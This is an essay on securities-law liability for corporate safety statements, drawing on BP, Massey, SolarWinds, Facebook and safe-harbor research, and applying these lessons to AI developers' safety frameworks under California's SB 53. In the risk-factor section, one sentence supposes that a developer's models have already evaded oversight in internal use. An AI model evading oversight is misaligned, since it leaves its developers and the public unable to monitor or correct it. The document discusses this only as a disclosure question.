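In 2005 an explosion at a BP refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker told BP to build a single system for managing the risk of such accidents. BP agreed and reported its progress to investors for years. In April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. Eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig died and more than four million barrels of oil spilled, as Judge Ellison recounts in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (2012).

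Ellison sorted BP's statements by how specific they were. He dismissed the claims about its "commitment to safety" and "safety culture", according to The Race to the Bottom, a law blog. The twelve statements he let stand concerned BP's progress on the Baker panel's recommendations, the rate at which oil was escaping after the explosion, and BP's ability to respond to a spill, for which it had specified how many barrels it could recover per day. Investors also had to show that BP's executives knew the truth or were reckless about it. Chief executive Tony Hayward's public role counted against him because he had made process safety a special focus of his job, as The D&O Diary's *BP Deepwater Horizon Securities Suit Though Narrowed Survives Dismissal Motion* (2012) reports.

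The investors then added claims about the new safety system. Hayward had written that it worked by "governing how every BP project, site, operation and facility is managed". But BP applied the system only to sites it owned and operated, and it leased the Deepwater Horizon from a contractor. In early 2010, contractors owned the rigs at six of the seven Gulf wells BP was working on. Ellison (2013) allowed part of the expanded complaint to proceed in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*. BP could have avoided the dispute by writing "every site we own and operate".

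Ellison later refused to let people who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a class, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. These investors wanted compensation for the fall in the share price when the disaster happened. That would be fair to those who would not have bought the shares had BP been honest about its safety, but others would have bought anyway, perhaps at a slightly lower price, and a single trial could not separate the two groups. In 2016 Ellison granted much of BP's request for judgment without a trial, according to Cornerstone Research's *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation*. BP paid $175 million to settle with a class of investors who had bought after the explosion, while the company was understating the size of the spill. The safety claims that had survived dismissal produced no class-wide payment. Investors in an AI developer could face the same difficulty after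 a catastrophe, since most of their loss would come from the event and only a small part from any misleading statement about safeguards.

Massey Energy, a coal company, fared worse than BP. After two of its miners died in a fire in 2006, Massey tried to rebuild its reputation. It told investors that "safety first" was "not just a slogan", that its safety record was better than the industry's, and that its rate of injuries causing lost workdays had fallen from 2.05 in 2007 to 1.67 in 2009. In April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. Inspectors had issued more than 500 citations there in 2009 and shut down parts of the mine 54 times. According to the investors' complaint, summarized in the Southern District of West Virginia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*, Massey had the worst fatality rate in the country.

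In 2012, Judge Irene Berger refused to dismiss any part of the case. She wrote that Massey appeared to have defrauded the market by leaving out "the extent of its safety compliance record", as quoted by Insurance Journal (2012). Even the falling injury rate was suspect, since one miner told investigators that the company paid injured men to sit in the bathhouse to avoid filing a report. Massey had offered screenshots from the mine regulator's website, presumably to show that investors could have looked up the violations themselves, but Berger declined to consider them. Massey's new owner settled for $265 million.

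After the explosion, Massey said that it did not condone safety violations and strove to comply with all regulations at all times. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, also faced criminal charges over that statement. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate safety standards but acquitted him of lying to investors and the SEC. A claim that a company strives to comply is hard to prove false beyond a reasonable doubt.

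A New York judge made a similar distinction in a later coal case. Investors accused Peabody Energy of misleading them about its safety practices, a mine fire, and its chances of reopening the mine. The judge let the claims about the fire proceed and dismissed the rest, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action*.

The SEC has also brought safety cases of its own. In 2022 it sued Vale, a Brazilian mining company whose dam at Brumadinho collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. Vale had told investors in its sustainability reports that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that auditors had certified all of its dams as stable. The SEC alleged that Vale had known for years that the Brumadinho dam did not meet international standards and had obtained stability certificates by fraud. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million.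 A court might treat the claim about "strictest" practices as puffery on its own, but whether auditors certified the dams, and did so honestly, is a question of fact.

In November 2018, a month after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, Boeing assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that an internal board had already identified the plane's flight-control software as a safety issue and that Boeing had begun to redesign it. After a second crash in March 2019, Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the public that there had been no gaps in the plane's certification, although they had information to the contrary. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge decided whether the November statement was puffery. Such a boast would ordinarily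 be a strong candidate, but people had just asked whether this particular plane was safe, and Boeing knew about a specific problem that it did not mention.

### The security policy on SolarWinds' website

SolarWinds sold software that companies and government agencies used to manage their computer networks. In late 2017 it posted a Security Statement on its website to reassure customers. The company claimed in the statement to follow a well-known federal cybersecurity framework, build its software by a secure method, monitor its network, enforce complex passwords, and give each employee only the access their job required. In December 2020 the company disclosed that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in its software updates. The share price fell by about a third within weeks.

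In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. The case is the closest securities law has come to a dispute over an AI safety framework. SolarWinds had published a technical policy on its website, mainly for customers, about how it controlled a danger that outsiders couldn't inspect, and the SEC claimed that the company did not follow the policy.

In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer let the fraud claim over the Security Statement go ahead against both SolarWinds and Brown, focusing on the passages about passwords and access. According to the SEC, the company had routinely given administrator rights to employees who didn't need them and had protected one server with the password "solarwinds123". The SEC also said that Brown had known about such problems for years and had described the company's critical assets as very vulnerable in an internal presentation.

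The company argued that it had written the statement for customers rather than investors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC SolarWinds Case Mostly Dismissed by SDNY Court* (2024) explains that Engelmayer rejected this because the statement was on a public website where investors could also read it. He also readily found the statement material. SolarWinds sold software to customers who cared a great deal about security, so a reasonable investor would want to know if the company's own security was poor. The same argument would work against an AI developer whose customers choose it partly for safety, but it is weaker for risks to people who are not customers.

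Engelmayer dismissed the rest of the case:

- **Press releases, blog posts and podcasts.** SolarWinds and Brown had spoken in general terms of the company's high security standards. This was puffery.
- **Risk factors.** The SEC complained that the company had used the same general warning about cyberattacks from 2018 to 2020 while its internal problems grew. Engelmayer found the warning stark enough. He added that a more detailed one could help attackers.
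- **The announcement of the hack.** The SEC said that SolarWinds' first Form 8-K about the attack left out two earlier incidents at customers. Engelmayer thought this judged the company with hindsight, since it had disclosed the attack quickly and was still investigating.
- **Internal controls.** The SEC argued that poor cybersecurity violated a law on "internal accounting controls". Engelmayer held that the law concerns financial accounting. He also held that misjudging two incidents did not show that the company's system for deciding what to disclose was defective.

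SolarWinds' only public statement still in dispute was the document with checkable details. The company would have been better off legally if that document had contained only vague generalities.

The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but the SEC's commissioners still had to approve it. In November the SEC dropped the case instead. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing does not explain what changed. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) says that the agency was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The SEC dismissed the claims with prejudice, so it can't bring them again, and the defendants paid nothing.

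The withdrawal left Engelmayer's ruling in place. Other judges may follow it, but a trial court's decision doesn't bind them. The withdrawal also shows how much enforcement depends on who runs the agency, since the SEC had come under new leadership in 2025. Investors had already sued over the hack themselves and settled for $26 million. SB 53 does not provide for private suits like theirs as a backup to government enforcement.

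### Statements that go stale

SolarWinds' Security Statement was allegedly false from the day it went online. A safety framework could instead be accurate when published and become false later, if the developer changes its practices without updating the text.

A company generally has a duty to correct a statement that it discovers was wrong when made. Courts disagree about whether it also has a duty to update a statement that was true at the time but has since become misleading. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), investors argued that an engine maker should have revised its optimistic statements about warranty costs once those costs began to climb. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, held that there was no duty to update, because fraud depends on what the speaker knew when making the statement.

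*Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001) shows how much this allows. Abbott, a drug and diagnostics company, filed its annual report in March 1999. Eight days later, the Food and Drug Administration sent it a letter demanding that it fix long-running quality problems and threatening penalties. Abbott kept quiet for months. In November it agreed to pay a $100 million fine and stop selling 125 products. Investors argued that the company should have amended its annual report when the letter arrived. Judge Frank Easterbrook disagreed, writing that "we do not have a system of continuous disclosure." The report was accurate when Abbott filed it, so it needed no correction. The company could wait for its next scheduled report unless a specific rule required it to speak sooner.

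The Second Circuit leaves slightly more room for a duty to update. In *In re Time Warner* (1993), a media company with more than $10 billion of debt had announced that it was seeking foreign partners to invest in it. The talks went badly, and it began to consider issuing new shares, which would reduce the value of existing ones. The court found no duty to update the hopeful statements about partners, because they contained no definite prediction. But it held that a company that announces a goal and its plan for reaching it may have to disclose an alternative plan once that alternative is under active and serious consideration. A developer that has told investors it will protect its models in one way, and is seriously considering a cheaper one, might therefore have to disclose the cheaper one.

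In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission. They can sue only over a half-truth, a statement made misleading by what it leaves out. In Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example, a child who eats a whole cake commits a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert. The case concerned a Macquarie subsidiary that stored high-sulfur fuel oil. A United Nations agency had adopted a limit on sulfur in shipping fuel that threatened the market for this oil, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings, even though SEC rules require companies to report known trends. In 2018 it disclosed that customers were giving up storage space, and its shares fell about 41 percent.

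The decision still lets the SEC enforce its reporting rules, and Section 11 still covers omissions of required facts from a registration statement. But it gives companies another reason to be brief. Investors sued Massey for boasting about safety without mentioning its violations. Had Massey not discussed safety at all, they would have needed some other misleading statement to sue over.

### Risks described as hypothetical

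Companies must disclose risk factors in their filings. Lawyers often add pages of them, hoping to qualify for a safe harbor that protects many forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings. But a warning can be misleading if the company writes that something "could" happen when it already has.

Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that any failure to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data" and harm its business. By then the company knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on its users. In 2023 two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that investors could sue because Facebook had presented the risk as purely hypothetical, even though it had not yet suffered any known damage to its reputation. The dissenting judge replied that a warning about the future implies nothing about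 the past, and that Facebook had disclosed in the same section that hackers had attacked its systems before. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it, which left the ruling in force.

Other appeals courts are more lenient, as the lawyers Eth and Greer explain in *The Risk In Disclosing Risk Factors* (2024). The Sixth Circuit treats risk factors as statements about the future only. In a 2015 case it dismissed a suit against the owner of KFC, which had warned about food safety problems in general while allegedly knowing that some of its Chinese chicken had tested positive for drug residues. Most other circuits fall in between, allowing a suit if the harm the company warned of has already occurred or is almost certain. One medical device maker warned that losing distributors "could" hurt its sales but did not disclose that it had just lost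 one. Under that standard it was not liable, because investors had not shown that its sales had suffered yet.

Many of the largest AI developers are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, so they face the strictest version of the rule. If one of these companies has models that have already evaded oversight in internal use, it would be unwise for the company to tell investors only that its models "could" do so.

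Eth and Greer advise companies to write that a risk "has occurred in the past and may also occur in the future" where that is true, to revise risk factors instead of recycling them, and to list fewer of them. This advice also helps readers, which is unusual. Here the threat of a lawsuit pushes companies to say more about what has happened.

### Two ways to write a framework sentence

By contrast, companies usually face pressure to describe their policies vaguely. Dorsey & Whitney's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal Securities Fraud* (2019) observes that the court, by comparing Cigna's text with Jinkosolar's, effectively gave companies guidance on how to describe their compliance policies. A careful lawyer will prefer "we expect to devote significant resources" to a description of round-the-clock monitoring teams.

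Suppose a large AI developer with publicly traded shares is choosing between two invented sentences for its safety framework:

- **Specific:** "An outside evaluator tests every frontier model for biological-weapons risk before we release it."
- **Vague:** "We are committed to rigorous testing and expect to involve outside experts where appropriate."

The table gives the likely result in three situations.

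| What the developer does | Specific sentence under securities law | Specific sentence under SB 53 | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the sentence but never hires an evaluator | Fraud, if the sentence was material, executives knew or were reckless, and investors lost money as a result | Breach of the framework at the first release, and probably a false statement too | Probably puffery for investors; a breach of SB 53 is hard to prove |
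| Tests its first models, then quietly stops | Often no duty to update, but repeating the sentence to investors would be a new false statement | Breach at the first untested release | Same as above |
| Deletes the sentence, then stops testing | The deletion alone probably gives investors no claim | Lawful, but the developer must publish the new text and a justification if the change is material | Nothing to delete |

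SB 53 makes the most difference when a developer stops the testing it described without disclosing the change. Under *Stransky* and *Gallagher*, the company could argue that its statement was true when written and that it had no duty to tell investors about the change. That argument fails under SB 53, because the developer must comply with its published framework for as long as the text remains in place. The attorney general can also sue before a disaster, whereas investors usually have no loss to sue over until one happens.

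The law also requires a large developer to address all ten topics, so the developer can't stay silent, which is the safest option under *Macquarie*. It can still use vague wording.

SB 53 adds to the pressure for vague wording, but how much depends on the amounts at stake. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while Massey's settlement was $265 million. A listed developer's lawyers will probably worry more about investor lawsuits than about the attorney general, at least until someone establishes how to count violations. A privately held developer has less to fear from investors, because shareholders can't easily sue as a class without a market price that reflects the company's statements. SB 53 may be the main legal reason for such a company to watch its wording.

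Companies can avoid liability without being vague. None of the companies in these cases faced liability for a specific claim that was complete and true. A developer that tests only its most capable new models could say exactly that and name the exceptions. It could keep that promise, and readers would learn which models go untested. But the exceptions might make the company look bad, which is presumably one reason BP did not advertise that its safety system left out most of its rigs in the Gulf.

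If investors sued a developer for breaking its framework, the developer would probably cite *Hewlett-Packard* and argue that a document it must publish by law is no reason to buy its shares. The investors would have a good reply, because the Ninth Circuit excused HP on the ground that a code of conduct only describes how people should behave, whereas California requires a developer to follow its framework. Readers are entitled to assume that a company is obeying the law, so a specific sentence in a framework looks much more like a statement of fact than anything in HP's code did. The argument wouldn't work for vague sentences, which a developer can obey without doing very much.

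## The safe harbor for forward-looking statements and studies of its effects

Specific forecasts are especially risky for a company because events can prove even an honest one wrong. Share prices often fall sharply when a company misses a forecast, and shareholders could then sue over the forecast whether or not anyone had lied. By the mid-1990s, members of Congress worried that this risk had stopped managers from telling investors what they expected, which a congressional report called a "muzzling effect". In December 1995 Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which created a safe harbor for many forward-looking statements.

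The SEC had already tried something similar with a 1979 rule that protects forecasts a company makes in good faith and with a reasonable basis. *Carrot or Stick* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) argues that the rule offers very little protection. One difficulty is that a judge can rarely tell from a complaint whether a forecast was reasonable, so a company might have to hand over internal documents, or even go to trial, to show that it was. Congress wanted a safe harbor that could end weak cases early.

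### The two prongs and their limits

The safe harbor, in § 78u–5 of the U.S. Code, protects a forward-looking statement from private suits in either of two situations, which lawyers call prongs:

- **Meaningful warning.** The company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results materially different.
- **No actual knowledge.** The investors fail to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading. If they sue over a company's statement, they must prove that an executive officer made or approved it with that knowledge. Recklessness, which is enough for most Rule 10b-5 claims, is not enough here.

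The definition of a forward-looking statement covers financial forecasts and also management's "plans and objectives" for future operations and products. A listed AI developer's statement to investors that outside evaluators will test its next model would probably qualify, but a claim that evaluators had tested its last model would not, because it concerns the past.

The SEC can still sue over a statement that the safe harbor protects from investors' lawsuits. The harbor excludes financial statements, takeover offers, and companies that courts or agencies have found in violation of the antifraud laws within the past three years. It imposes no duty to update a forecast, so it does not resolve the courts' disagreement about outdated statements.

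The safe harbor also excludes initial public offerings and covers only companies that already report to the SEC. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a parallel provision for the Securities Act of 1933, has the same restriction. A company filing its first Form S-1, as Anthropic has, therefore describes its plans without this protection. It can still invoke the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which judges may find that clear warnings kept an optimistic statement from misleading anyone. But the law firm Venable warns in *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) that the defenses are not always interchangeable. The SEC can lift the exclusions by rule.

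### Disagreement over "meaningful" warnings

Congress did not define a meaningful warning, and appeals courts have set different standards. The Eleventh Circuit took a lenient view in *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (1999). In August 1996, after a bad quarter, the generic drug maker Ivax announced that its unusual challenges were "now behind us". On September 30, the last day of the third quarter, it predicted a $43 million loss for that quarter and listed five reasons. In November it reported that the loss was $179 million, including a $104 million goodwill writedown, an accounting charge for businesses that had lost value. Neither earlier announcement had mentioned a possible writedown, and investors alleged that Ivax had deliberately left it out.

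The court dismissed the case. It held that a company must warn of important factors but need not name the one that later makes the forecast wrong, because warnings about other risks of similar size give investors enough notice. It also held that if the warning is meaningful, the company's state of mind is irrelevant. The court interpreted "forward-looking" broadly. It counted "now behind us" as a prediction, since only later events could show whether it was true, and it protected the whole list of reasons even though some were established facts.

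The SEC thought the opinion went too far, arguing that it would let a company list minor dangers while knowingly leaving out a much greater one. In *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (2000), the court declined to consider the argument because nobody had raised it earlier.

The Seventh Circuit was stricter in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated* (2004). Baxter, a medical products company, missed analysts' expectations in July 2002, and its shares fell from $43 to $32. The trial judge found the company's long and fairly specific list of warnings sufficient. On appeal, Judge Easterbrook disagreed. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, he found nothing in the record showing that Baxter had named the risks that mattered most when it made its forecast. The investors were entitled to look for evidence in the company's files. He was also troubled that Baxter's warnings had stayed the same while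 its risks changed.

Easterbrook's test gives companies a reason to tell investors what worries them. It also weakens the safe harbor, because a company that has to open its files to prove its warning was adequate has already lost much of the protection Congress intended. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), which had urged the Supreme Court to take the case, complained that the ruling "eviscerates" the statute. The Court declined to hear the case in March 2005, according to WLF's *Baxter International Inc. v. Asher* (2005).

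*Slayton v. American Express* (2010) shows that a company may escape liability for a false forecast even if its warning was inadequate. Pillsbury's *Second Circuit Provides Guidance* (2010) reports that in the spring of 2001, American Express predicted substantially lower losses on its high-yield bonds for the rest of the year. Its warning mentioned "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector". According to Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA*, the Second Circuit found this too vague to be meaningful but still dismissed the case because the investors had not alleged enough facts to show that the company knew its forecast was false.

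After *Slayton*, a company with an honest forecast may not need a good warning. The warning matters most when investors have evidence that executives knew the forecast was false. Under *Harris*, a good warning protects even such a forecast, but courts had begun to disagree about this by 2004, according to an article in Securities Regulation & Law Report (2004).

### Effects on forecasts

If the threat of lawsuits had been keeping managers from making forecasts, they should have made more after 1995. But the SEC at first found that companies were not using the harbor to publish more or better forward-looking information, according to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*. One explanation was that courts had barely begun to interpret the law, so companies did not know how much protection they had.

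Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) compared forecasts by high-technology firms before and after the act. According to Nelson and Pritchard's summary, firms were significantly more likely to issue forecasts after it passed. Technology companies are a sensible group to study because their volatile share prices make them frequent targets of lawsuits. But the late 1990s were also a technology boom, when managers had more good news to predict, so the law may not explain all of the increase.

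Other research that Nelson and Pritchard review makes the legal explanation more plausible. American companies issued fewer forecasts of both good and bad news than companies in Canada, where shareholders sue less often. Firms also reduced their disclosure immediately after being sued. The safe harbor seems to have reduced the threat of lawsuits. After 1995, an early warning of disappointing earnings was less likely to lead to a lawsuit, and courts were more likely to dismiss suits over forward-looking statements.

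A later study used a different legal change, the SEC's 2005 requirement that most public companies include risk factors in their annual reports. Many companies already did so voluntarily, partly to qualify for the harbor. Allen Huang and Amy Zang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), working with a former doctoral student, compared these companies with those that began only when the rule forced them to. According to HKUST, the late starters then made more forward-looking statements. The researchers argue that managers treated the compulsory warnings as legal cover for their forecasts. The effect was especially strong among late starters that investors had sued before, which fits this explanation.

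Most of the additional statements were optimistic, while the number of pessimistic ones barely changed. HKUST presents the increase as a benefit to investors because it gave them more information. That is plausible if fear of lawsuits had kept managers from sharing honest good news. But the same pattern would appear if the shield had made exaggeration less risky, a danger the researchers call a "license to lie". Telling these explanations apart would require checking how often the new forecasts came true, not just counting them.

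A similar safe harbor for AI safety plans may also work less well than the existing one has for earnings forecasts. Investors learn within months whether a company met its forecast, and a manager who keeps missing loses credibility even if nobody can sue. An AI developer may promise safeguards for a model it won't build for two years, and outsiders may never learn whether those safeguards worked. With the same legal protection, the developer would have less reason than the manager to be careful about what it promises.

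### Effects on warnings

The safe harbor also gave companies a reason to write warnings. Nelson and Pritchard tested whether the companies with the most to gain from these warnings wrote better ones, and what happened when the SEC made them mandatory. They estimated each company's chance of facing a securities class action, then sampled 181 companies that ranked in the riskiest tenth at least once between 1996 and 2004 and 112 that stayed in the least risky 60 percent. They collected the warnings from these companies' annual reports for 1996 through 2010.

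The median high-risk company wrote 265 words of warnings in 1996 and 6,602 in 2010. The median low-risk company never wrote more than 600 words while warnings were voluntary. Its warnings grew sharply after the 2005 rule, which narrowed the gap in length, but they usually stayed less than half as long as the high-risk group's. Low-risk companies' warnings also became easier to read.

To measure how much companies copied their warnings from the previous year, Nelson and Pritchard broke each text into overlapping three-word sequences. They divided the number of sequences that appeared in both years' warnings by the number that appeared in either. Identical texts score 1, and warnings from two different companies typically scored about 0.01 or 0.02. The median year-to-year score was 0.61 for companies at high risk of being sued and 0.77 for those at low risk. The high-risk companies revised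 their warnings more but still reused most of the text.

Low-risk companies' copying scores fell in 2005, when they had to write new warnings, and then quickly returned to their old level. Nelson and Pritchard found no significant difference in how much low-risk and high-risk companies copied after 2005. Since the low-risk companies were copying about as much as they had before, the high-risk companies were probably copying more.

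Longer warnings also contained some real information. While warnings were voluntary, if a high-risk company wrote more than its size and other characteristics would predict, its shares tended to move more with the market over the following year and to be more volatile for company-specific reasons. The length of low-risk companies' warnings predicted neither. Once warnings were compulsory, longer ones predicted company-specific volatility in both groups but market risk in neither. The rule seems to have made low-risk companies' warnings more informative and high-risk companies' warnings somewhat less so.

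Companies also wrote more when their risk of being sued rose, but did not write less when it fell. Deleting an old warning has almost no benefit and could look bad in court.

The low-risk companies are the more useful comparison for AI frameworks. A privately held developer with few investors who might sue has little legal incentive to publish much about its risks, so a mandate may well improve its first framework. The findings on copying give less reason to expect improvement from the annual review, especially since SB 53 lets a developer complete the review without changing the framework.

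### The SEC's plans in 2026

SEC Chair Paul Atkins, who helped create the 2005 risk-factor rule as a commissioner, now thinks it has gone wrong. In a speech in Dallas on February 17, 2026, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he said he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night" but got "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary whenever the risk factors exceeded fifteen pages, hoping that companies would shorten them, but many kept the long version and added a summary.

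Atkins suggested that the SEC or each company could publish a separate list of risks that affect almost every company, such as natural disasters and new legislation. Annual reports could then refer to the list instead of repeating it. Alternatively, the SEC could create a new safe harbor for companies that fail to discuss the effects of publicized events likely to affect most companies. Companies would then have less reason to list every conceivable danger.

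Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault, lawyers who represent investors, criticize both ideas in *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling* (2026). They doubt that companies would shorten their warnings, because long ones help them in court. They also object that Atkins focuses on what worries managers, whereas the Supreme Court defined materiality by what matters to a reasonable investor. They ask whether Facebook could have escaped liability for its misleading warning about data misuse by calling such misuse a general risk. It probably couldn't under Atkins's wording, since one consulting firm's misuse of Facebook data was unlikely to affect most companies.

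The boundary would be harder to draw for AI. If a model helped criminals attack thousands of businesses, the attack would be a publicized event affecting most companies, including the model's developer. Other companies might reasonably leave it out of their reports, but the developer's investors would need to know about it. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* predicts that courts will disagree about which events are likely enough to affect most companies.

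The SEC does not appear to have proposed a rule based on either idea. The disclosure overhaul it proposed in November concerned executive pay, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). But on May 19 it made a more drastic proposal, under which most companies would no longer have to include risk factors in their annual and quarterly reports. WilmerHale explains that the full rules would apply only to companies that have been reporting for at least five years and have at least $2 billion of shares in public hands. That would exempt 81 percent of public companies.

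In a statement on the proposals, Atkins (2026) defended the threshold by noting that the remaining companies account for about 93.5 percent of the market by the value of publicly held shares. This is reassuring about small companies, but even a huge new AI developer could omit risk factors from its annual reports for its first five years. Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026) names SpaceX as a company that could benefit.

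The proposal would largely return exempt companies to the arrangement of 1996 to 2004, when they wrote warnings mainly to qualify for the harbor. Nelson and Pritchard's results suggest that the companies with the most to fear from lawsuits would keep writing warnings. A large AI developer with volatile shares would probably be one of these companies, though it could decide which risks to include.

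Two other changes would affect what companies say about their plans when they sell shares. A newly public company could use a short registration form for further share sales immediately, instead of waiting a year. Because those sales would not be initial offerings, the 1995 safe harbor could cover the plans the company describes in them. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reports that Atkins also wants to loosen the "gun-jumping" rules, which restrict what a company may tell the public while it prepares to list its shares. Companies could then say more before an offering, but the safe harbor would not protect those statements unless the SEC also extended it.

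### SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable statements

SB 53's exception for statements that were both honest and reasonable is much closer to the SEC's 1979 rule than to the 1995 act. The table compares them for three kinds of forecast that turn out to be wrong. Its last row covers California's separate duty to comply with the framework.

| Rule | Honest and reasonable forecast | Honest but careless forecast | Knowingly false forecast with a good warning |
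|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 act, in private suits | Protected | Protected | Protected under *Harris*; courts have disagreed |
| SEC's 1979 rule | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 53's ban on false statements | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 53's duty to comply, if the forecast is a commitment in the framework | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The numerical example from the discussion of disclosure theory shows why the conditions of a liability shield matter. Under a disclosure duty, the firm chose a strong pledge worth 8 over a vague one worth 5 only if compliance cost less than 2, because even a compliant firm ran a small risk of breaking the pledge and losing 50. Now suppose the entire loss of 50 is legal liability.

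If the law protected every firm that printed a good warning, the firm could break its pledge without penalty. It would make the strong pledge, collect the full 8 and spend nothing on compliance. If the law instead protected only firms that had made a real effort to comply, keeping the pledge would be worth 8 minus the cost of compliance, and neglecting it would still be ruinous. The firm would then keep pledges that cost up to 3. Protecting effort rather than warnings therefore encourages ambitious promises that the firm means to keep.

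SB 53's exception comes close to protecting developers that make an effort, since a developer would struggle to show that a promise was reasonable if it never tried to keep it. The exception gives developers less certainty than the 1995 act gives companies, because a court must examine the facts to decide what was reasonable. This uncertainty matters less under SB 53 than it would in securities law, where thousands of shareholders may sue, because only California's attorney general can bring a case for penalties.

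But the exception covers only statements. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that by the end of next year it will protect its model weights against hackers working for foreign governments. It hires experts, spends heavily and misses the deadline. Because the promise was honest and reasonable, making it was lawful, but the developer has still failed to comply with its framework. Investors who sued a listed company over the same promise would almost certainly lose.

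A cautious developer could write that it "aims" to reach this level of security, or move the goal to a separate document and keep only easy commitments in the framework. The separate document would have to be honest and reasonable, but failing to meet a goal in it would not obviously break the law. A court might still treat the document as part of the framework if the developer relied on it to cover one of the ten required topics.

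California could reduce this incentive by extending the good-faith exception to goals that a developer misses despite a serious effort. The exception would not need to cover a failure to run a promised test or hire a promised evaluator, since the developer largely controls those steps.

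## Measurements of boilerplate in annual reports

The copying score that Nelson and Pritchard used on risk warnings measures one kind of boilerplate, text that a company reprints from its own previous report. A company can also use the same wording as other companies, or write new sentences that contain no facts. Researchers measure these kinds separately, with software that counts phrases and names in tens of thousands of filings.

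### How the measures work

Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, measured boilerplate by looking for shared wording. They listed the four-word phrases in a country's annual reports, picked out the extremely common ones, and dropped those that regulations probably require. A report's boilerplate score is the percentage of its words that are in sentences containing at least one of the remaining phrases. Plagiarism detectors use similar logic. Different authors rarely choose the same string of words by chance, so a phrase that appears in almost every report probably reveals little about any one company.

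*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) measures repetition over time by looking for eight-word phrases that also appeared in the same company's previous report, and calls text with such phrases "sticky". Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measure specificity with a Stanford program that tags people, organizations, places, dates, times, percentages and sums of money. They count text with more tags per thousand words as more specific.

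Suppose a company's warnings consist of two invented sentences of 14 words each:

- "A breach of our systems could have a material adverse effect on our business."
- "In March 2026, a breach at our Dublin data center cost us $4 million."

The first sentence contains "material adverse effect on", a stock phrase in American filings, so all 14 of its words count as boilerplate. The second contains no stock phrase, so the boilerplate score for the pair is 50 percent. The program tags nothing in the first sentence and tags a date, a place and a sum of money in the second. Three tags in 28 words is about 107 per thousand. If the company reprints both sentences next year, both become sticky, but the other two scores stay the same.

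Each score can mislead on its own. The sentence about Dublin is still informative when repeated, and a company has no reason to reword an accurate account of a past event. Changing the first sentence to "hackers might do us serious harm" would remove the stock phrase without telling readers anything more. A company could raise its specificity score by adding its street address. None of the scores can show whether the breach in Dublin happened.

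The shared-phrase measure would also work poorly on AI safety frameworks. It needs a large number of documents, and few developers publish a framework. Many of the phrases the frameworks share would come from the statute. Other measures need only one developer's documents, such as counting the evaluators, dates and numbers in a framework or comparing it with the previous version.

### The growth of the annual report

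Dyer and colleagues examined 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. Boilerplate and "sticky" (recycled) text roughly tripled, growing faster than the reports did. Names and informative numbers became sparser.

The researchers also counted the words in sentences that a company repeated word for word within the same filing. The median rose from 800 words in 1996 to almost 3,300 in 2013. This is probably an undercount, because a repeated sentence isn't counted if the company changes a single word. *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same researchers, reports that by a standard readability formula, a reader needed 21.6 years of formal education to understand the median 2013 report.

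Dyer and colleagues adjusted for size, debt, losses, lines of business and other characteristics, since companies might have written more because they had become larger or more complicated. Reports still grew by about 4 percent a year and boilerplate by about 6 percent. The trends were similar in a constant set of companies.

They used latent Dirichlet allocation to find out what the new text was about. The software groups words that tend to occur in the same documents into topics, without being given a list of subjects. "Actuarial", for example, is much more likely than "derivative" to occur in a pensions topic. The software treats each report as a mixture of topics and estimates the share of each, and the researcher then labels the topics by reading their most common words. Multiplying a topic's share by the length of the report gives a rough count of the words on that topic, wherever they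 appear in the report.

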